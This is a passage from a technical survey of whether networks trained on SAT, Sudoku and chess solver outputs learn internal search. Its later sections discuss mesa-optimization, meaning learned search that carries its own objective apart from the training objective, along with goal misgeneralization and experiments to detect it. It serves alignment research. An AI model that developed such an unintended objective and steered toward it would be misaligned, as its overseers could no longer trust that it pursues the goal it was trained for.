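The version of SAT-ACT that only imitated CaDiCaL's choices also reduced CaDiCaL's work. A solver's scores contain little information before the first conflicts, but some of the training choices came from later in the search. The network may have learned to make such informed choices earlier. Adding the comparisons between options improved the results on all three families, with the largest improvement on PS.

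CaDiCaL often solves these formulas in milliseconds, less time than the network's calls take. To test running time on harder problems, Sun and colleagues trained another version of the network on older SAT Competition problems and ran it on the 1,200 problems from 2023 to 2025. Each problem allowed at most three calls, which took about nine seconds each. CaDiCaL solved 773 problems with the network's advice and 768 without it. On the 752 problems solved both ways, the advice cut total time by 10%, including the calls, and the verdicts always agreed.

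### NeuroSAT and its single bit of supervision

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018), the best-known early attempt to learn SAT, trained a network called NeuroSAT without solver traces. The training data were random formulas with 10 to 40 variables, in pairs that differed in one literal. MiniSat labeled each formula only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

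NeuroSAT represents each literal and each clause as a list of 128 numbers. In each iteration, it updates every clause's list using messages from the clause's literals, then updates every literal's list using messages from the clauses that contain it and from its negation. After 26 iterations, the network computes a numerical vote for each literal and averages the votes to predict whether the formula is satisfiable.

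NeuroSAT correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables. Its votes at first weakly favor "unsatisfiable" for every formula. For many satisfiable formulas, they then switch over a few iterations to a confident "satisfiable". The literals' vectors then form two clusters, and making one cluster true and the other false usually satisfies the formula. Selsam and colleagues recovered solutions to 70% of the satisfiable formulas this way, although the training labels contained no solutions.

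NeuroSAT can solve larger formulas by running for more iterations. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solved under 10% with the number of iterations used in training and 25% with four times as many. In this respect, it is more like the Sokoban network than like a transformer that answers in one pass, such as the 2-SAT network that tests all 32 assignments. NeuroSAT also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded graph problems such as colouring. Survey propagation, a hand-designed message-passing method, solved none of these by itself, so the researchers concluded that NeuroSAT had learned a different algorithm.

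They describe this algorithm as discrete search. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) instead finds similarities between networks of this kind and two approximation methods, belief propagation and semidefinite programming. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) interprets them as continuous relaxations of MaxSAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. A relaxation lets variables take values between false (0) and true (1), adjusts them gradually and rounds them at the end. In one simple version, the penalty for a clause is the product of how false its literals are, so the total for the small formula is

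(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + x₁(1 − x₂) + x₂(1 − x₃) + x₂x₃ = 1.

The penalty is 1 whatever the values, so every assignment violates exactly one clause. A method that looks only for improvements would find none, but it wouldn't prove that none exists. NeuroSAT has the same weakness. On unsatisfiable formulas it keeps changing its lists without settling and never reaches a confident prediction. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same design on formulas in which every unsatisfiable example contained one of a few small contradictions. It learned to recognise those contradictions with 100% accuracy, but probably by memorising them.

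If the relaxation account is right, NeuroSAT doesn't perform internal search in the narrow sense, because it adjusts one tentative assignment and never compares alternatives. MiniSat labeled its training problems as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and NeuroSAT learned to predict only those labels, using a different method from MiniSat's. Only Pan and colleagues' networks learned to carry out their teacher's search from start to finish.

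| Network | Decisions | Propagation and backtracking | Clause learning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues' trained transformers | Network | Network | Absent | Network |
| ImitSAT and SAT-ACT | Network for three or five at most, otherwise solver | Solver | Solver | Solver |
| NeuroSAT | Absent | Absent | Absent | Network |

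## Learning Sudoku and other logic puzzles from solver steps

Sudoku is a satisfiability problem that usually takes more deduction than guessing. The standard puzzle is a 9-by-9 grid with nine 3-by-3 boxes, and every row, column and box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Some puzzles require no guesses and others require many, so researchers can test separately whether a network has learned to deduce and whether it has learned to search.

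### Why the order of the cells matters

A smaller version uses a 4-by-4 grid, 2-by-2 boxes and the digits 1 to 4. In the grid below, the clues are in bold, and each empty cell shows its *candidate set*, the digits that don't yet appear in its row, column or box.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 or 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 | **4** |
| Row 2 | **3** | 2 or 4 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
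| Row 3 | 2 or 4 | **1** | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 3 or 4 | **2** | 1 or 3 |

A cell with only one candidate is a *naked single*, and this grid has four of them. A *hidden single* is a digit that fits in only one cell of a row, column or box. In row 1, for example, 3 fits only in the third cell, although 1 is also a candidate there. Filling in either kind of single is a case of unit propagation.

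A solver might start by writing 2 in the second cell of row 1, which leaves 1 as the only candidate for the first cell. A network that fills the grid from left to right has to fill the first cell while both 1 and 2 are still possible there. To rule out 2, it has to work out that placing 2 there would leave the second cell with no candidates. On a full grid, the first cell may depend on a long chain of such steps, and the network has to complete them all in one forward pass.

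Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, measured how much the order matters. Their solver uses seven common human strategies. Two of them, naked and hidden singles, fill cells, while the other five only remove candidates. For example, if two cells in a row both have exactly the candidates 4 and 7, no other cell in that row can contain either digit. The training log lists only the row, column and digit of each filled cell, so the network has to work out the eliminations internally.

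The researchers excluded every puzzle that the seven strategies couldn't solve, which left 1.9 million of about 3 million. The logs therefore contain no guesses or backtracking. They trained transformers with eight layers and 42 million parameters on 1.8 million of these puzzles. The training data listed the cells in random order, in a fixed order from top left to bottom right, or in the solver's order.

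| Training order | Cells correct | Whole puzzles correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Fixed | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Solver's | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Solver's, beam search of width 3 | 96.07% | 91.36% |
| Solver's, beam search of width 5 | 98.03% | 94.21% |

The solver-order network's cell accuracy without beam search (94.23%) is easy to confuse with the share of whole puzzles it solved with the wider beam search (94.21%). Beam search keeps the three or five most probable partial solutions at each step instead of only one. This search runs outside the network, but it ranks partial solutions by the network's probabilities and never checks them against the rules of Sudoku.

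The network's errors cluster in a few puzzles because one wrong digit makes the later deductions wrong too. If the errors were independent, the network would solve a puzzle with 50 empty cells only about 5% of the time. It actually solves 87% of puzzles, so it must get almost half the empty cells wrong in the ones it fails, assuming these have about as many empty cells as the others.

To find the source of the first mistakes, Shah and colleagues used the solver to pick an easy cell at each step, so the network only had to predict the digit. The solver-order network then filled 99.02% of cells correctly, which suggests that its main difficulty was finding a cell it could fill. It most often missed cells that were easy because of their box, perhaps because the input gives each cell's row and column but not its box. The same hints raised the random-order network's accuracy by only about three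 points, to 54.57%, so that network had not learned the deductions either.

Finding an easy cell means scanning the board for a possible deduction. Shah and colleagues describe this as search, but it isn't internal search because it doesn't involve trying a digit and working out where it leads. They acknowledge that their puzzles never require backtracking, because every correctly filled cell is progress.

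### Zebra puzzles and candidate sets

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Zebra puzzles, which give verbal clues about a row of people and their attributes. A clue that Rose is in the first position fills in a value immediately, while a clue that the beer drinker is somewhere to the left of the indigo house helps only in combination with other clues. The puzzles had three to six people and three to six attributes. The researchers added clues to each puzzle until a solver that combined at most three clues at a time could finish it, so these puzzles don't require guessing either.

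The network trained in the solver's order solved 91.17% of the puzzles, or 92.04% with beam search. Training in a fixed order solved 79.36%, far more than fixed-order training did in Sudoku, and training in random order solved almost none. The researchers attribute the high fixed-order result to the many small puzzles in the test set, which a network may be able to solve without a helpful order.

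The researchers also tested whether the Sudoku network keeps track of candidates. They read the candidates from the network's output instead of training a probe. They could prompt the network for a digit in any empty cell, even if it would have filled another cell next. If the solver had k candidates for that cell, they compared these with the network's k most probable digits. The average overlap was 93.2% with 35 cells filled and 99.4% with 75 filled.

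The network was never given candidate lists in training, but this test somewhat overstates the match. The solver supplies the number of candidates, and the researchers used only puzzles that the network solved. Late in a puzzle, most cells have one candidate, so the test then measures little more than whether the network can predict the correct digit. It also can't show whether the network uses candidate sets to choose its next move.

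### Rows, columns and boxes inside the network

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, examined the internal state of a similar eight-layer transformer. Its training logs came from a solver that fills naked singles first, then hidden singles, and guesses when neither rule applies. The logs mark the start of each guess and each failed branch. The network solved 97.5% of 150,000 new puzzles.

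The researchers trained linear probes on the network's state just after it had read the clues. Probes for the digit in each cell were right at most 80% of the time. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a digit were perfect in the middle layers. With nine digits and 27 rows, columns and boxes, there are 243 such facts, and together they determine the candidates for each empty cell.

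Probes for each cell's candidates were also perfect in some layers, apparently because the network combines the facts about rows, columns and boxes. Suppose the direction that represents "3 is a candidate here" is the sum of three perpendicular directions of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. The cosine similarity between two cells' directions would then be 1/3 if the cells share one of these units and 2/3 if they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65, and almost zero for cells that share none.

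They then tested whether the network uses this information. In 300 positions where it was about to place a digit, they changed its state as if the digit were already in the cell's row, column and box. At the most effective layer, the score for that placement fell from 16.8 to about −8, and the network's first choice changed in 99.7% of cases. In 73% of cases, its new first choice was a legal move on the original board. The researchers note that this evidence comes from a single patching method.

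Some attention heads in the middle layers apply the constraints of particular rows, columns or boxes. One head attends to columns 4 to 6, where it lowers the scores of digits that a column already contains and raises the scores of missing digits. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements rose by 1.4 in those columns and fell slightly in a group of columns that the head doesn't specialise in.

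Before the last feed-forward step, the network already ranks the correct digit for a naked single (a cell with only one candidate left) first among the nine possibilities in 98.8% of cases. The last step contains 91 neurons that each respond when one particular cell is a naked single. Ten cells have two such neurons and the other 71 have one. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell almost equally, so it affects which cell the network fills rather than which digit it writes there.

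Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons on 1,000 boards with at least two naked singles. They took the neurons for the cell that the network was about to fill and set their activity to its average value. The correct placement's score fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the scores of the other naked singles rose slightly. These neurons therefore help the network find a cell it can fill, which is the step where Shah and colleagues' network made most of its mistakes.

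This account covers only naked singles. To find a hidden single, the network has to compare the cells of a row, column or box and identify the only one where a digit fits. The study doesn't explain how the network does this, how it chooses a guess, or how it detects that a guess has failed. The study also can't explain the five elimination strategies in Shah and colleagues' solver, because the solver that produced this network's logs didn't use them.

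### Learning to guess and go back

Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025), in *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, had already trained a network of the same design as Shah and colleagues' on solver logs that include guesses. The solver uses only naked and hidden singles. When these run out, it guesses a digit and continues. If it reaches a contradiction, it marks a dead end and tries another digit in the same cell, much as DPLL reverses a decision. The trained network writes the guesses, dead ends and corrections itself.

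The trial-and-error network solved 99.5% of the puzzles that the seven strategies can solve, compared with 87.2% for Shah and colleagues' network without beam search. On an unfiltered set, the figures were 98.9% and 67.2%. The seven strategies can solve about 63% of the unfiltered puzzles, so these results imply that the trial-and-error network solved about 98% of the rest and the earlier network about a third.

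The earlier network could not write down a guess and take it back, so it may have solved that third by filling in probable digits that happened to be right. But the two networks differed in more than backtracking. Giannoulis and colleagues also generated new puzzles throughout training, included puzzles that require guesses, represented each move by one token instead of three, and used a loss that counted every valid next move as correct.

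They also found that random Sudoku puzzles rarely require a deep search. In about 99.8% of them, one well-chosen guess lets the two simple rules fill the rest of the grid. The researchers therefore trained another version only on guesses that work. If a guess doesn't lead to a solution, the attempt restarts without any memory of it. If the network gives working guesses a total probability of P, the expected number of attempts is

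1 / P,

and the researchers trained the network to minimise the logarithm of this number. A total probability of 0.5, for example, means two attempts on average.

This version solved 99.8% of random puzzles, more than the version that could backtrack through several levels of guesses. It needed a median of 1.5 guesses, compared with 2.3 for picking a random empty cell and always filling it correctly, because many correct digits don't help enough to finish the puzzle. The network had learned to estimate which guesses would be productive without searching, which made a longer search almost unnecessary on these puzzles.

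Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained some networks on complete depth-first searches and others on only the steps that led to the solution. At test time, the networks trained only on solution steps could make many separate attempts, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right. With equal computation, the networks trained on complete searches did better on Sudoku and worse on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used.

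Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the depth of the search. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three steps, so starting again takes little work, whereas a Sudoku solution has dozens of steps. The Countdown search was also inefficient, and the network trained on it copied its unnecessary steps. When the researchers removed one intermediate step from the training logs, the network did about as well as the one trained on solutions alone. This suggests that it could do part of the search internally when it wasn't trained to write out every step.

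### Repeated computation without a log

Recurrent networks can also learn hard Sudoku from solutions alone. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that can produce a complete draft of the grid from its internal state after each round of computation. It trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, where a strong conventional solver backtracks an average of 22 times per puzzle. HRM solved 55% of the test puzzles.

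A transformer of the same size that answered in one pass solved none after training on the same 1,000 puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) concludes from results like this that single-pass models can't solve these puzzles, whatever their capacity. But the single-pass transformer in the HRM paper solved 16.9%, mostly easy ones, after training on 3.8 million puzzles.

The HRM paper compares the network's successive drafts to a depth-first search, because wrong digits appear and later disappear. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) found a different pattern in the internal state. On a single puzzle, the error usually falls quickly, stays level for many rounds and then drops suddenly to zero. Sometimes the network settles on a wrong answer and never leaves it.

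Ren and Liu compared these wrong answers with a count of rule violations,

E = Σ max(0, number of times a digit appears in a unit − 1),

where the sum covers every digit in every row, column and box. A row with three 5s adds 2 to the count. In one example, the network was stuck at a state where small changes raised the count, even though a correct solution lay further away. A depth-first search would return to an earlier guess, but a method that only reduces violations can get stuck there. Ren and Liu don't claim that HRM actually minimises this count.

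Other failures suggest that HRM hadn't learned the deduction rules in a general form. It sometimes failed when only one cell was empty, the simplest possible naked single. Its training puzzles were all hard, and adding partly completed ones fixed this failure. Relabelling the digits, for example by swapping the 1s and 7s, makes no difference to a solver that applies the rules, but taking a majority vote over HRM's answers to nine relabelled versions of each puzzle raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding partly completed training puzzles and votes from ten stages of training raised it to 96.9%.

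Later networks of this kind are smaller and more accurate. *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network that solved 87.4% of the puzzles. A version with four layers and fewer repetitions solved 79.5%. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), a version that chooses among several noisy attempts reached 98.75%, and a recurrent diffusion model reached 99.90%.

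Running a model for more steps also helps. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two Tiny Recursive Models on 1,000 especially hard puzzles for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. The share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for a model with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for one without. Once the attention model found a solution, it almost always kept it.

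A benefit from more steps would not show that a network is searching, because more steps would also help a network that moves from one draft to another until it reaches a stable solution. The 125 puzzles that the attention model never solved had slightly lower difficulty ratings than the others. This is evidence against the model searching as a conventional solver does, but the ratings may not reflect what is difficult for a different kind of search.

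Researchers know less about how these networks work internally than about the naked-single neurons. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained probes on HRM's internal state that detected rule violations with about 88% accuracy. But removing the directions these probes used affected HRM's answers no more than removing random directions. Replacing HRM's main internal state with the state from another puzzle shifted its answer toward that puzzle's clues, so the state as a whole affects the answer. Rodrigues and Kang describe HRM as gradually refining a solution. Their average accuracy curves rise smoothly, but this is compatible with the sudden jumps Ren and Liu found, because puzzles jump at different times.

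A measure of puzzle difficulty should also separate long deductions from guesses. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) grades boards by the number of rounds of naked and hidden singles that a reference solver needs. When the solver gets stuck, it receives one correct digit and continues, so the measure leaves out the work spent on wrong guesses. A small recurrent network solved 80% of these boards in its first stage and improved on the hard ones for about 16 stages. Repeated computation can therefore help with long chains of deduction even without a search. Grading the same boards by wrong guesses too would show how much of a recurrent network's improvement comes from puzzles that require search.

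## Does predicting a searcher require searching?

Networks trained on the output of search programs have learned deduction rules, heuristics, look-ahead and, in a few cases, search. Some AI-safety researchers expect search to become more common as networks improve, because they think a network can't predict an optimizer well without becoming one. The argument has five steps:

1. A network can have a low loss on a searcher's outputs only if it is right about problems that didn't occur in training.
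2. The simplest function that is right about these problems performs a search.
3. Training favours simple functions.
4. The network will therefore search.
5. A network that searches has an objective of its own.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied most of these steps in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, although they mainly discussed reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the idea to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including one that predicts the next word. *Institutional AI* (2026) still relies on the idea to conclude that capable systems are likely to become mesa-optimizers.

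### Problems outside the training data

Chess supports the claim about new problems, since Ruoss and colleagues could rule out memorisation as an explanation for their network's play.

The loss is an average over the problems in the training data, many of which may not require search. Random Sudoku puzzles rarely need more than one guess, and random graphs rarely require looking more than two steps ahead. A network can therefore predict most of the labels without searching, even if a search program produced all of them. A low loss shows that the network generalises, but not that it could handle the rare problems that require search.

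### The compression argument

The claim that the simplest function performs a search rests on a comparison with memorising. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a long, complicated maze, where a list of every turn gets longer as the maze grows, but a path-finding program of fixed length works for any size. Similarly, one tree search guided by heuristics works for every chess position. Search is thus a compressed version of the behaviour it produces. Compression requires some regularity, so a classifier trained on random noise would gain nothing from compression.

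Variety in the training problems strengthens the argument. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Suppose training can supply P bits in total and there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different response. The trained network can itself supply x bits in whatever situation it meets, but giving it this ability costs f(x) bits of training. Training divides the rest of its budget among the situations, so each one receives

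(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Searching gives a network more bits per situation once there are enough different situations. In an invented example, P = 1,000, f(x) = 50x, and search can supply at most 10 bits per situation. With 10 situations, a network that doesn't search gets 100 bits for each, and one that searches as much as it can gets only 60. With 1,000 situations, the first gets 1 bit for each and the second gets 10.5.

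Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its main assumption, that different positions need completely different responses, doesn't fit chess. A heuristic against leaving the queen where a pawn can take it helps in millions of positions, so training effort doesn't have to be divided among them. The relevant number of situations is much smaller than the number of positions, but nobody knows by how much.

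Comparing search only with memorising also leaves out other short methods. Filling in a maze's dead ends and tracing a path up a tree from the goal both solve any number of new problems with a few general rules, and small networks have learned both. Hubinger and colleagues present search as only one example of a compressed solution. *Institutional AI* goes further and claims that encoding responses directly would take exponentially more parameters than search, but it doesn't consider these other methods.

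In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues also wrote that an ordinary network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well without a search program. Leela's look-ahead partly supports this. But the evidence covers one or two lines of play in selected puzzles, which is far less than a tree search, and the network still plays at master level.

### A broader idea of search

johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, defends the compression argument with a different idea of what a learned search would be. It wouldn't list complete plans and reject most of them. It would accept any goal from a wide range and return a plan, mostly by reasoning about constraints. A person with a full calendar who needs groceries first looks for a free hour and only then picks a shop, because time is the constraint that rules out most plans.

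Such a search needs heuristics, but johnswentworth argues that a general method can generate them, without a long list of special rules. The method drops some of a problem's constraints, solves the easier problem and uses the solution as a guide to the original one. Ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives the distance estimate that guides A*. Search also breaks problems into smaller ones of the same kind. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle contains a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, so one procedure that accepts any start and goal can replace many special ones.

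A broader definition of search makes it more plausible that the most compact solution is a search, but also makes search harder to identify. One reader objected that the definition seems to include standard matrix methods that calculate the best solution without considering any others. A network could satisfy the broader definition without performing internal search in the narrow sense.

The broader definition suggests a test. If one procedure serves many goals, the goal must be an input to it, as NicholasKees and janus point out. In A* this input is a coordinate, and in Monte Carlo tree search it is an evaluation function. An experimenter who found the corresponding part of a network could replace it and check whether the network plans for something else. A chess network always has the same final goal, so it may not represent that goal separately. It could still have a separate representation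 for intermediate goals such as winning the queen, in which case the same procedure should also work for trapping a rook. None of the chess experiments found a component like this.

### The cost of computation

In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that the compression argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. The usual measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour, and it ignores how long the program takes to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items.

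According to Vendrov, human programmers often write the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, because their time costs more than a computer's. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of limited size to give the best approximate answer. That computation might have 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any calculations used for search are unavailable for anything else, and Vendrov suspects that the result is often a large collection of partial heuristics.

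Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They expected mesa-optimizers to be more likely when training favours short programs and less likely when it favours fast ones. They conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem is never a mesa-optimizer. They also noted that developers use far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favours doing the optimization during training and leaving the network with finely tuned heuristics.

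A separate dispute is whether training prefers short programs at all. johnswentworth argues that it does, because more settings of the weights produce a short program than a long one. Suppose a network has 100 weights with ten possible values each. A short program that fixes 40 of them leaves 60 free, so 10⁶⁰ settings produce it. A longer program that fixes 60 leaves 40 free, so only 10⁴⁰ settings produce it. If training starts from random weights, it is much more likely to find the shorter program.

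Vendrov objects that gradient descent, at least with the common penalty on large weights, favours solutions with a small sum of squared weights, which need not be short programs. For example, one weight of 1 adds 1 to this sum, while four weights of 0.25 applied to four copies of the same feature have the same effect but add only 0.25. The penalty therefore favours spreading a computation over many parts, which suits a collection of heuristics at least as well as a single search procedure.

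Vendrov also argued in 2022 that if most of a model's weights were free, researchers should be able to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but they had managed a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even a factor of two would mean an enormous number of free directions. These directions may also combine many weights, so that no single weight can be deleted. Bushnaq's calculations suggested that the two kinds of simplicity may be closely related, which would weaken Vendrov's objection.

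Even if search is the best solution, training may not reach it. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that an optimization algorithm may not help until much of it is in place, whereas a heuristic can help from the start. The graph networks may be an example, since they had enough layers for path merging but most failed to learn it on larger graphs.

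Vendrov accepts that the objection has limits. Randomised mazes have few regularities to exploit, so search may be efficient compared with the alternatives. A network might also use many heuristics to guide a small search. After reading johnswentworth's reply, Vendrov became substantially more willing to expect learned algorithms similar to A*, because there are general methods for generating heuristics. But Vendrov thinks the argument from repeated subproblems applies only to recurrent networks, since a standard transformer can't run the same layer again within a forward pass.

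The experiments mostly fit this more limited position. The clearest internal search is in the Sokoban network, which reuses its weights at every step and was trained on levels with few shortcuts. Vendrov guessed that AlphaZero's policy network doesn't search when it plays alone, though it might make similar mistakes because it learned to imitate a search. Another participant in the discussion thought it clearly does search, and the two concluded that they probably meant different things by "search".

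### Accuracy on the hardest problems

A defender of the argument can accept that heuristics are enough for average problems but insist that they fail when a network has to be right about the hardest ones. The way the loss is calculated gives this reply some support. Suppose a network gives the teacher's move a probability of 0.99 in the 98% of positions that are easy, and 0.1 in the 2% that require a long calculation. The hard positions then account for about 82% of the average loss. Raising the probability there to 0.5 would lower the average loss over six times as much as halving the loss on the easy positions. As heuristics improve, more of the remaining possible reduction in loss comes from the positions they can't handle.

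But a network that would benefit from searching may not have room to search. If a problem needs more sequential steps than the network has layers, a step-by-step search won't fit, and the network may stay wrong or even rely more on heuristics. In the graph-connectivity experiments, problems beyond the network's range strengthened its rule based on counting edges. Ruoss and colleagues could not close the gap between their network and Stockfish, and they suggest that closing it may take a new design or better training rather than just a larger network.

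To predict Stockfish perfectly, a network would also have to reproduce the mistakes Stockfish makes with 50 milliseconds per move. A network that searched better than Stockfish would get those labels wrong.

The argument is therefore most convincing for problems that are too irregular for heuristics but small enough to search within the available computation. The 2-SAT network that checks all 32 assignments and the graph networks that merge sets are in this range. Most of chess is outside it, because many positions have useful regularities and the hardest ones need longer searches than a single pass allows. Requiring more accuracy pushes a chess network toward look-ahead, but the network can still look ahead in only some positions and approximate in the rest.

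### Search outside the forward pass

A network that writes out intermediate steps before it answers is not limited to a fixed amount of computation, which weakens the objection that search requires too much of it. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour mesa-optimizers because a system that can store intermediate results has more time to compute. A written trace is this kind of memory, so the network can search over many passes by using what it has already written, even if it does not search within any single pass.

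The search can also happen in a program that calls the network, as when Leela plays with Monte Carlo tree search. Sandmann and colleagues found that the complete engine, given enough search, recovers winning moves that the network overrides when it plays alone. However, the network's last layer increases the amount of search needed to recover them.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network benefits less from learning to search when the system already has a built-in search. This applies less clearly to Leela. A program carries out the search during play, but according to Monroe and colleagues, the network still has to predict which moves that search will choose.

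How easily someone can identify a search's goal depends on where the search happens. In a tree search, the goal is in the program and the value estimates. In a maze trace, it is the goal cell in the prompt, which a user can change. A search within a forward pass may have no goal that anyone can read directly. Written traces are an advantage only if the answer depends on them, and the maze networks trained on swapped traces found correct paths without using the written search.

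### Three ways to involve a goal

The last step of the argument is that a network that searches has its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the *base objective*, which training uses to select a network, from the *mesa-objective*, which the network's own search uses to select outputs. Under their definition, every mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective, since a search needs some way to rank its options. The step is therefore true almost by definition, but only in a weak sense of "objective". The safety concern is about networks that steer toward the same outcome in many situations, including unfamiliar ones.

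A network can use a goal in its computation without doing this. To predict Stockfish's move, for example, it might check whether a rook could give mate and pass the result to the square where the first move lands. "Mate is good" is then one part of a calculation whose output is a prediction. Similarly, von Oswald and colleagues (2023) argued that transformers can fit a small regression to the examples in a prompt, which means reducing a prediction error within the network. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, accept this as a possible form of mesa-optimization but don't consider it agentic behaviour.

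A network can also represent someone else's goal. If its training games came from players with different aims, it could predict their moves better by inferring each player's aim. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting people may require something like a copy of human judgement, including motives, and that a network could reuse this copy for its own optimization. But a network can model a player who wants to win and use that model only to predict the player's moves.

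To pursue a goal, the network would also have to choose its outputs because they lead to a certain result, and keep doing so when its surroundings or the usual route to that result change. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for a coherent objective of this kind, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

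As long as the teacher plays well, training data may not show whether a network has learned to predict the teacher's move or to choose the winning move. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent could have learned to go to doors or to red things, and only a maze with a blue door and other red objects would show which.

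Predicting a searcher and pursuing its goal require different outputs when the searcher makes a mistake. If Stockfish misses a win in its 50 milliseconds and recommends a move that only draws, a network that predicts Stockfish should give the drawing move, while a network that pursues wins should give the winning one. The imitation loss is lower for the drawing move, so training on a searcher's outputs works against pursuing its goal in these cases, provided that the network can foresee the mistake.

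### Experiments that could tell them apart

Researchers could test whether a network pursues winning or only predicts its teacher by using mistakes that the teacher makes regularly. A network might give the better move because it failed to predict the mistake, so they would first have to show, with probes and patching, that it represents both the winning line and the teacher's likely error. If it then outputs the error, it is using the winning line to predict the teacher. If it outputs the winning move even though this makes its predictions less accurate, that would be some evidence that it pursues winning.

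A second experiment could train one network on two versions of Stockfish, one that plays to win and one that plays to lose all its pieces, with a prompt token identifying the version. If patching the internal representation of that token made the same look-ahead components favour losing lines, the network would represent the teacher's goal as something it can change. If the network had separate components for the two teachers, each might compute with its own fixed goal. A network that kept playing to win even when the token identified the losing version would be closer to pursuing a goal.

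Neither experiment tests whether the network steers events over time, because its answers don't affect which problems come next. If they did, a predictor should still give its best prediction each time, whereas a network that pursued a result might give a worse one to reach a position it rates more highly. Ordinary imitation training gives no reason to expect steering, because the dataset is fixed and the network's answer to one position doesn't change the next.

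Results so far also suggest that a network doesn't always use what it computes. In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela's network represents the winning continuation but plays another move, even though the training target favours the winning one. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding an algorithm inside a network doesn't guarantee that the algorithm determines the output. They ask whether this kind of training can ever produce models that reliably output a computed solution rather than a habitual one.

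The Sokoban network is the best example of a network that acts on its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels that represent paths had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The network's objective is still hard to state, because its preference for short routes looks like part of its goal but is a side effect of how it searches. The network also learned from rewards rather than from a teacher, so although it shows that training can produce a mesa-optimizer, it doesn't show that imitation does.

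### Training an imitator to win

Fine-tuning on wins changes the base objective. Training no longer rewards copying the teacher's mistakes, and in self-play the network's moves determine which positions it gets next. Training can therefore favour moves because of the positions they lead to. This doesn't show that the network's own computation changes, because after training its behaviour depends only on its weights, not on why training selected them.

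Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's network this way, expecting rewards for game results to restore some of the winning moves that the last layer overrides. But the network improved mostly in positions where it had almost chosen the right move. This looks more like a change in how it weighs what it already computes than a new ability to search.

When the network was trained further only to win, with no penalty for moving away from the original network, it became more likely to play short mates, but its probability of playing the whole solution to a mate in five fell to about 7% of its earlier value. With the researchers' preferred penalty, it improved on mates of every length tested. But that penalty keeps the network close to the original's predictions of the search's visit counts, so it was still partly being trained to imitate the search.

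Longer fine-tuning might have larger effects. The researchers measured moves and playing strength but not the network's internal computation. Running the test with the teacher's mistakes before and after fine-tuning would be more informative. If the network represented the winning line before fine-tuning but played it only afterwards, fine-tuning would have changed how it uses its look-ahead. To show that the network had also acquired a goal, researchers would have to find the same preference for winning in positions and variants unlike those in the self-play games.
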